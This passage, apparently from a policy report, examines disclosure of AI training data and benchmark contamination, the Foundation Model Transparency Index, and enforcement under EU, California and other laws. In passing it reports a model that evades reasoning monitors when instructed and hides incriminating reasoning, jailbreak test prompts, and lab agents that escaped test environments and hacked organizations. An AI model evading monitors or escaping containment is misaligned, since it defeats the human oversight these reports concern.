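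For the domain list, OpenAI described kinds of website, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", so a publisher can't look up its own name. Site owners can look for GPTBot in their logs, but they can't tell from the logs which of the copied pages OpenAI kept for training.

OpenAI also used the same wording to describe public datasets in its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 summaries. The data may have stayed the same, or OpenAI may have reused the text without checking whether it was still accurate. The GPT-6 Astra summary is meant to cover "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which could include GPT-6.2 Astra. But it gives August 6, 2026 as the latest collection date, which would be wrong for any later version trained on newer data.

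### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The EU summaries cover only training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual index, makes a broader comparison, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator specifies what a company has to disclose to earn the point. Twenty indicators concern data: 12 on how the company acquired it, 3 on how it processed it and 5 on its properties, such as size and languages. For each way of acquiring data, one indicator requires the company to disclose the five biggest sources. Another nine indicators cover computation.

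The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. Six of the 13 did not, so the researchers gathered public information about them, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. The companies could then dispute or clarify their scores.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but the two editions differ in several ways.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
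|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public information | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 | 41 | 95 |

The first two editions used the same indicators, but the new method in 2024 let companies publish facts they had never released, which accounts for part of that year's rise. For 2025, the researchers rewrote many indicators, added questions about subjects such as usage data, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the 17-point fall is not a like-for-like measure of disclosure.

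However, some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between 2 and 6. Mistral's score may have fallen partly because it did not submit a report. But Meta did submit one, and the new indicators applied equally to Google and Amazon, so neither the method nor the indicators easily explain why Meta's score fell by half.

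IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed six things that no other company did. xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Those two and Mistral formed the bottom group, which averaged 15, and none of the three had submitted a report, so low scores can reflect a lack of effort as well as deliberate secrecy. Anthropic did not submit a report either, but it disclosed some things that OpenAI did not, along with everything that OpenAI did except its policy on keeping and deleting data and its rewards for people who report flaws.

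Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the cards, which contain much more detail about safety tests than about training.

Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher than the others. Most of the gap came from areas such as usage policies, so it is not good evidence that the code led companies to disclose more about their data.

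### Whether open-weight developers do better

Open-weight developers let anyone download the finished model, so outsiders can run tests that a company's online service may block. But having the model doesn't show them what data it was trained on.

In the 2025 index, open-weight developers fell into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The five averaged about 50, compared with about 35 for the eight companies with closed flagship models. Without IBM, the open-weight average would be about 39, so IBM accounts for most of the difference.

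A company's business model was a better guide to its score than whether it released open weights. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may ask harder questions about training data before signing a contract. However, Amazon, which the researchers put in the same category, scored only in the middle.

Chinese developers, many of which release their weights, also have a mixed record. DeepSeek published its R1 model's scores after every stage of post-training, which is better than anything in the training section for GPT-6 Astra. But the AI Accountability Lab found no EU summary from DeepSeek. A company can publish technical details that impress other researchers and still disclose little that would help a rights holder.

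Smaller developers often publish no documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an earlier study of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, which found that only 44.2% of models had a model card. Ai2 and the Institute of Foundation Models are unusual in documenting their data as well as releasing their weights.

### The matters that developers report best and worst

Developers report provenance better than the other three matters, mainly because the law requires them to. The EU summaries are vague, but they contain names, dates and ranges that the same companies leave out of their cards. OpenAI had the information about GPTBot and Common Crawl when it wrote the GPT-6 Astra card and chose to leave it out.

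Disclosure about post-training ranks second, though the useful details are scattered. OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of their base models in late 2026, in documents separate from their cards, and Google reported in a safety report that it had accidentally penalized written reasoning. The training section for GPT-6 Astra explains only in general terms that reinforcement learning teaches the model to try different strategies and recognize mistakes. It doesn't give the amount of computation used or a score for the base model.

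It also doesn't state whether any reward or penalty applied to the model's written reasoning. This omission is serious because, elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, is less likely to include incriminating information in it, and could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to. An evaluator would want to know whether something in training had encouraged this, and a sentence about which graders could see the reasoning would be a good start.

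Developers report contamination much less well. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they studied, not even IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This is especially disappointing because OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer had all passed Zhang and colleagues' survey about a year earlier by reporting overlap statistics for older models. The two studies may have set different standards, but some companies probably also did not repeat the analysis for their newer models.

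A developer can add a newer test instead of measuring overlap. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. OpenAI acknowledged concerns that models might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another version of the test from flaws dating from June to August 2026.

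This is a sensible response, and the EU summary helps show how well it works. OpenAI's crawl ended in about May, before any of the new flaws came out, but the company collected some other data as late as August 6. The new test is therefore much less exposed to contamination than the old one, but the dates alone don't rule out contamination. A reader needs both the launch post and the EU summary to learn this, and would still have to ask OpenAI what it collected between May and August.

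Developers are worst at reporting which benchmarks they knew about while building the model. Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires this, and developers have little to gain from volunteering it. OpenAI's account of its safety tests for GPT-6 Astra comes closest to a good disclosure. The company built one set of tests from jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety training. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. If GPT-6 Astra resists those prompts as well as the others, its training probably taught it more than how to recognize one attacker's style.

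OpenAI also warned that it had designed these prompts to defeat its earlier models, which explains why those models scored lower. Picking prompts that defeat an old model makes it look worse than it is, which is the reverse of the selection effect. Some of GPT-6 Astra's lead on the test therefore comes from the choice of prompts, and readers can allow for this only because OpenAI disclosed it. The card's training section doesn't give this kind of information for coding or mathematics benchmarks, so a buyer can't tell from it whether OpenAI used them to choose which version to release.

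## Enforcement in the European Union

European regulators can demand far more information about a model's training than OpenAI or Anthropic publishes in its model cards. But the law keeps most of that information confidential, and very little of it concerns benchmark scores. A developer can therefore comply with the EU AI Act without disclosing anything about contamination in its model card.

### Who sees which document

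The European Commission's current text of *Article 53* of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for the authorities, separate documentation for customers who build on the model, a copyright policy and the public training content summary. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds a Model Report for models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced models, whose effects could spread across the EU market.

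| Document | Who sees it | Provenance | Contamination | Benchmarks known during development | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone | Sources, in broad terms | Absent | Absent | Data sources only |
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Detailed | Not named, but "filtering" could include it | Not named, but "validation" data could include them | Methods and computation, but not the share of the gains |
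| Customer documentation (Annex XII) | Companies that build on the model | Type, origin and curation of the data | Not named | Not named | Absent |
| Model Report | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | General description | Named as an example, for tests of systemic risk | Not named | General description |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the public summary supports two of the AI Accountability Lab's complaints about summaries, that some are hard to find and that some cover a whole family of models. Under the FAQ, a developer should publish the summary on its official website "in a clearly visible and accessible manner", and wherever it distributes the model. One summary can cover several models only if the content would be identical for each.

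A developer that trains a model on new data after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The rule also applies to OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI meant that summary to cover later releases.

The technical documentation must be much more detailed. A developer has to write it and keep it up to date, but hands it over only when an authority requests it. *Annex XI* of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists the minimum contents. They include the origin of the data, how the developer selected and filtered it, the number of data points, the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices and the amount of computation used. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also give the evaluation methods and results and describe any fine-tuning.

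An authority can learn a lot about provenance from these disclosures, but what it learns about benchmarks depends on how the developer interprets the words "filtering" and "validation" in Annex XI. Searching for test questions is a kind of filtering, but the annex never mentions contamination, so a developer could describe only its filters for spam and personal details. "Validation" data usually means data that developers use to make choices during development, so a regulator could reasonably read it as covering development benchmarks, though a developer might not. The annex also does not require the base model's score, which is needed to work out what post-training added.

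Customers who build products on a model have a right to some of the same information. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* lists the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it. The developer can still protect its trade secrets. A bank that builds an assistant on the example model could learn this way that the training data included the twelve projects behind the coding benchmark, but only if the developer described its sources in that much detail.

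Developers that release a model under a free and open-source license, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from both sets of documentation unless the model has systemic risk. They must still provide the public summary. The AI Office therefore has no technical documentation to request for many smaller open models.

### The Code of Practice and its form

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) introduces a Model Documentation Form that gathers the information from Annexes XI and XII in one place. The law firm AKD explains in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* which items go to the AI Office, to national authorities and to customers, and notes that signatories keep the documentation for ten years.

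The form makes the documentation easier to compare but adds no field for contamination. It requires a list of the public versions that the documentation covers, according to a copy published by Dastra. A similar list would help readers of the public summaries, who often can't tell which models a summary applies to.

Only the safety chapter mentions the use of test data in training. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a standard of "high scientific and technical rigour" for tests of systemic risk. To meet it, a test has to give accurate results, predict the model's behaviour outside the test, and produce consistent results when repeated. One of the suggested ways to show accuracy is "preventing use of test data in training", for example by respecting canary strings. Others include using enough test questions, measuring statistical significance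 and repeating the test under different conditions.

This standard is good but narrow. It covers tests for four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It would not cover the example model's coding benchmark unless the developer used the score as evidence about one of those dangers. The methods it lists are also only examples, so a developer could cite a large sample and repeated runs without discussing contamination.

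Signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office. They may also have to publish a summary of the risks and safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. Outside researchers may therefore never see the evidence that a safety test was uncontaminated.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it accepted the standard for tests but not the documentation form. Meta and the big Chinese developers are not on the list.

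A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them. Every company must use the template for the public summary, whether or not it signs.

### When the duties apply

The duties began on August 2, 2025 for models that reached the EU market from that day on. The AI Office could enforce them from August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. For those older models only, they can omit information that no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they have to state and justify each omission.

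The example model came out in October 2026, so its developer had to publish a summary on the day of release, and the AI Office could act at once if it did not.

### The AI Office's powers

The Act gives the Commission several powers, which the AI Office mostly exercises on its behalf. They escalate roughly in this order:

1. **Request for information.** Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request the technical documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. The request has to state its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines.
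2. **Formal demand.** If a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can issue a second request. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a developer that ignores this one risks a fine.
3. **Evaluation of the model.** *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work.
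4. **Corrective measures.** Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a developer correct its documentation, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. **Fines.** *Article 101* sets a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations.

Article 101 is stricter than Euractiv's account of the second step. It allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, and for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A developer could therefore be fined for answering that it had removed all benchmark questions when it knew it hadn't searched its code, even though no rule required the search.

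The maximum fine is €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion. When setting a fine, the Commission has to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and what the company had promised under the Code. The fine for a missing domain list would presumably be much lower than the maximum.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure for fines. It took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It normally has five years to impose the fine, counted from the violation or, if the violation continues, from when it stops. Each formal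 step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Missing information about training data will rarely pose such a risk by itself.

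The regulation could help the AI Office check for contamination. An evaluation can include access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, with at least as much access as the developer's staff have. The regulation does not list training data among its examples, but with the weights, the AI Office could measure the model's probabilities, which many companies hide from outsiders. It could then, for example, run the order test on a safety benchmark without relying on the developer's account of its data.

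The Commission can also require a developer to stop logging what evaluators do. This protects the investigation and keeps the test questions out of the developer's future training data.

### What the AI Office has done so far

On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler thinks they show that the office now expects developers to have their documentation ready.

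Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. The Commission did not write to every developer of such models because it had already been in close contact with some.

The Commission sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said that it had chosen developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Earlier that month, the AI Accountability Lab had counted about 20 models without a summary. Under the Commission's criteria, a company that had published a vague summary and answered the informal questions might not have received a request.

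None of the questions Virkkunen described concerned contamination or the choice of benchmarks. The question about access for outside evaluators comes closest, since evaluators with enough access could look for contamination themselves.

By December 6, no follow-up decision or fine over a training data summary had become public. The companies' answers are not public either, and the Act protects the trade secrets in them. Outsiders will therefore mostly have to judge the requests' effect by whether the summaries improve. OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra nine days after the first requests went out, and the summary still listed no domains.

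The investigations that Bloomberg reported on December 4 concern a separate matter, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that got out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's response in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies.

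According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also wanted information about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. This request could lead the companies to disclose whether any training penalty applied to their models' written reasoning.

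*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests. The exemption is a much weaker defense for failing to publish a summary, because that duty begins when the model goes on the market.

### What the AI Office can't easily check

According to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission can verify that a developer has met the requirements and can act on complaints or on alerts from its panel of independent scientists. It will not audit the training data itself or go through it work by work to check whether the developer's summary is true.

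This limit matters much more for false answers than for missing ones. The AI Accountability Lab found that every summary lacked a list of domains, and the AI Office can act on that omission without an audit because anyone can see it. The office does need help to discover that a developer left an embarrassing source off its list. The complaint and whistleblower tools it has launched could supply some of that help. For example, a publisher can send in its server logs, and an employee may know what the company used.

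The AI Office's own template lets developers report the size of their training data in broad ranges, so the Office can't fairly punish a developer for doing so. It can get the number of data points privately through the technical documentation, but readers of the public summary won't see it.

WilmerHale also found it unclear whether developers should measure scraped content by file size, by tokens or in some other way. The choice can affect which sites appear on the domain list, because a site with a few long videos may rank high by file size and low by tokens. It is also unclear how much further training after release requires a new summary.

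The AI Office also depends on developers for most of what it knows about their tests. Uuk reports that three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and evaluation results, and the Commission to follow up its requests with its other powers if necessary.

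More staff and better tools would help, but developers would still have no duty to report contamination. The Commission could create one without a new law, because Article 53 allows it to amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops. It could add a line to each annex requiring developers to report the overlap between their training data and the benchmarks they publish scores on. This would inform regulators and customers, but the public would still depend on the template for the public summary. The Act says the summary covers the "content used for training". Benchmark questions in the training data fit that description, so the AI Office has a reasonable basis for adding them when it revises the template.

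## Enforcement in the United States and other countries

California's AB 2013 may already require developers to disclose which benchmarks they tested a model on. But the law names no penalty and no agency to enforce it, and xAI has asked a federal appeals court to block it. Other American laws do more to punish false statements about a model than to make developers explain how they trained it.

### How California can enforce AB 2013

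In *AB 2013* (2024), its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection predicted that the bill would be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including those that break other laws. If a developer posts no summary, the attorney general or a district attorney can ask a court to order publication and impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The penalty would be trivial for a large company if a missing summary counts as one violation, but it could be large if the court counts a separate violation for each Californian customer.

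Private citizens can sue under the same law only if they lost money or property because of the violation. An illustrator, for example, would struggle to show that her loss came from the missing summary rather than from the copying of her drawings. Industry groups wanted the bill to expressly rule out private lawsuits, but the committee saw no need.

*California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, said it was unclear which agency would enforce the law. The state's Justice Department, headed by the attorney general, seems to see enforcement as its job. According to Popular AI, the department requested money from the Unfair Competition Law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. Popular AI's account of the law, published eleven months after the duty began, describes enforcement as a possibility and mentions no case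 brought by the attorney general.

### Whether the law covers benchmarks

The legislative history of AB 2013 supports a literal reading of its broad definition of training, under which the summary must cover test data. The Assembly committee described the bill as requiring information about the datasets developers use to "train, test, and validate" their models. The committee suggested moving test data out of the definition, but the legislature kept it in. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024) records a complaint from industry groups that the definition "effectively captures all data". Both supporters and opponents therefore seem to have understood the definition broadly.

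The developer of the example model should therefore probably list the coding benchmark in its California summary, but it does not have to mention that the benchmark overlaps with the model's training data.

In June 2024 the bill still required "a description of any cleaning, processing, or other modification", which might have led developers to describe a search for test questions. The final law requires them to disclose only whether they cleaned the data and for what purpose.

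The law covers post-training. A developer has to post documentation again before it releases a substantial update, and the definition in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* includes retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes a system. A company that improves an old base model with more reinforcement learning can't simply rely on the summary it posted for the earlier version.

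### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law while the case continued.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law in an order dated March 4, 2026. (Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) dates the decision March 5.) He sided with xAI only on its right to sue. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), California had argued that xAI faced no real threat, but would not rule out enforcing the law against the company. Bernal found that xAI's partial disclosure and the state's silence together created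 a credible risk of enforcement.

### Trade secrets

xAI claimed in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It gave the example of legal data, for which most developers would think of court websites. A developer that also used less obvious sources might build a better legal model, and its rivals would use the same sources once they knew about them. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. xAI argued that publication destroys a trade secret completely and that California offers no compensation.

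Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's case too abstract. The company had not alleged that it used any unique dataset, that its datasets were unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. California similarly argued on appeal that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

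Courts routinely let companies submit evidence of a secret under seal, which avoids the awkwardness of proving it in a public filing. The legislature had also considered secrecy. The original bill called for a description of each dataset, but the Assembly committee worried that competitors could combine the descriptions to work out exactly what a developer had used. It therefore proposed the "high-level summary" that became law.

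xAI's argument is also narrower than it first appears. The company objected to the questions about intellectual property, personal information and cleaning only if California expected more than a "yes" or "no". And a count of benchmark questions found in the training data would reveal nothing about where the data came from, how much there was or how the company cleaned it. If xAI won on trade secrets, the ruling would therefore do little to protect a developer that wanted to hide contamination.

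### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a company's decision not to speak, and xAI argued that this protection covers facts it would rather not disclose. It wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. Under that test, a state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law closely fits that interest. xAI relied on an earlier case in which the same appeals court had applied strict scrutiny to a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated content.

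The company also accused California of favoring some viewpoints over others, because AB 2013 exempts certain systems for security, aviation and national defense. It added that exposing "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" was an attempt to influence what its models would write. Bernal replied that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and the Senate committee's analysis confirms this. The committee itself wrote that transparency "helps identify and mitigate biases", but helping customers notice bias is different from telling a company what its model may write.

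Bernal concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they give buyers information about a product. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial public interest and a law no more extensive than necessary. According to the excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but an injunction requires a likelihood. Later evidence could still show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law goes further than necessary.

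xAI argued that consumers care how well a model performs, lack the expertise to judge its datasets, and already get the information they need from xAI's model cards. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about the datasets. For example, a buyer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

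Bernal could have added that the test results xAI prefers are hard to interpret without information about training. In its motion, xAI says that its models have "consistently topped performance benchmarks" and offers this as evidence of its datasets' value. A high score is good evidence of that only if the datasets didn't contain the benchmark questions.

### Vagueness

xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and that a developer can't tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. The law's list of topics is also open-ended, so covering all twelve might not be enough. Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He also thought the list made the duty clear enough, even if it was not exhaustive.

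Bernal left open whether the law covers test data, which matters for benchmarks. The law refers in one place to data that developers use to "train" a system and in another to datasets they use in its "development", and xAI argued that the second group is much larger. Bernal wrote that settling the meaning would require more evidence of what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the terms. The committee analyses are an obvious source of evidence about intent, and they support including test data.

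### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California's brief, as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), called the summaries "classic commercial speech". The Knight Institute, which litigates free speech cases, supported the state. It argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

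The court heard the case on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reported that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because almost any fact about a model could help somebody compare it with another. The answer could also determine whether a state may require contamination figures. These are easier to justify as product information than a list of data sources because they help people interpret an advertised score.

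The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by November 28. It is considering only whether xAI should have temporary relief, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeals court rules. Developers still have to post their summaries.

### The frontier safety laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer than AB 2013 to requiring a model card. By the time a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can publish this information in a model card or system card.

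None of the required items covers where training data comes from, benchmark contamination, the benchmarks used during development, or how much of the gains came from post-training. A developer could copy the training section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, or leave the section out, and still comply.

SB 53 also defines a frontier model by computation, with a threshold of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used fewer, so the law may not require transparency reports for them. Anthropic publishes model cards anyway, but it could stop doing so for any model below the threshold.

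SB 53 is more useful against false statements. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, and it bars large developers from misstating how well they follow their published safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A developer might violate the law if it cited a test of dangerous requests as evidence that its model was safe, knowing it had trained the model on the same requests. An honest mistake would not be a violation, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Nor would a false claim that a score on an ordinary coding benchmark was free of contamination.

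New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow SB 53 closely, with the same revenue threshold. Developers above that threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state's attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, it addresses severe harm, so it gives buyers no right to learn how a developer obtained a benchmark score.

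Illinois's SB 315 has the same general aim and also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and could fill the biggest gap in the other two laws, which is that nobody outside the company routinely checks its statements against its records. For example, an auditor could check a claim that a safety test stayed out of the training data against the log of what the filter searched for. But auditors will have little reason to do that if the developer's safety framework doesn't mention contamination.

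### Misleading scores and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a misleading benchmark score without an AI-specific law, because the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. These include statements and omissions likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it.

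Two earlier FTC cases resemble the problem of contaminated or unrepresentative scores. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. The FTC alleged that the company had built the model to classify academic writing, so the advertised figure misled customers who wanted to check other kinds of text. In 2024 the FTC acted against IntelliVision, which had claimed to train its face recognition software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images.

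The developer of the example model would take a serious risk if it advertised that the model had solved 80% of "problems it had never seen", because 100 of the 500 problems were in its training data. Publishing the 80% with no explanation would be harder for the FTC to challenge, because the figure is true and the FTC would have to show that leaving out the clean score of 76% was likely to mislead buyers and affect their decisions. The four-point difference might matter if it put the model ahead of a cheaper competitor. A disclosure deep in a long model card might not help the developer much if the advertisement gave a different impression.

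The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can order the company to stop and to keep evidence that supports its future claims, then seek heavy penalties if the company breaks the order.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives too. The reported subjects don't include benchmark scores, but documents about safeguards could include safety test results, and a privacy inquiry could examine whether a company trained on its users' conversations in ways it hadn't disclosed.

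### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could replace these state laws with a federal standard or forbid states to regulate AI. The Senate rejected a long moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

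An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts, the agencies and Congress. In August, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had since filed in support of xAI in a different case, the company's challenge to a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images. That law restricts what a product may do, so the case won't settle whether a state can require a training data summary.

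Developers are also pressing for federal rules. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October, would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that the company promised to make the wording more precise. AB 2013 was still in force at the end of November.

The effect of any federal override would depend on what replaced the state laws. A federal rule that required overlap figures with every published benchmark score would be a good replacement for AB 2013. But a bill that covered only catastrophic risk and canceled all state rules on AI transparency would leave Americans with less information about training data than they have now.

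### China and South Korea

China makes developers disclose more to the government than to the public. Before a company offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, usually through a provincial office. The assessment covers the training data, mainly to keep out illegal and politically prohibited material. Officials can also require the company to explain the data's sources, size and type, and how people labeled it.

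The public sees much less. The authorities publish lists of approved services, with each provider's name and filing number, and a separate registry gives short descriptions of algorithms. A customer can confirm that a service has government approval but can't read the data section of its assessment. The AI Accountability Lab found no EU summary for DeepSeek, Alibaba and some other Chinese developers, but they may well have given much of the same information to their own government. The Chinese rules are designed to control what a model writes rather than to make its scores reliable, so contamination is not a main concern.

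South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, for uses such as medical care, hiring and lending, must be able to explain the system's results and give an overview of its training data, as far as technically possible. They must post the main points of their safety measures online but can leave out trade secrets. Developers of models above a computation threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations must also assess and reduce risks and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT rather than to the public.

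The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The required overview of training data could help a hospital judge whether a diagnostic system was trained on data from patients like its own. But the Act doesn't require a developer to disclose whether the test cases used to calculate an advertised accuracy figure were also in the training data.

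## Pressure from evaluators, journals, buyers and courts

Even where no law requires a developer to explain a score, benchmark owners can refuse to verify it and buyers can refuse to sign a contract until the developer does. Courts can go further and order a company to hand over its files.

### How ARC Prize verifies a score

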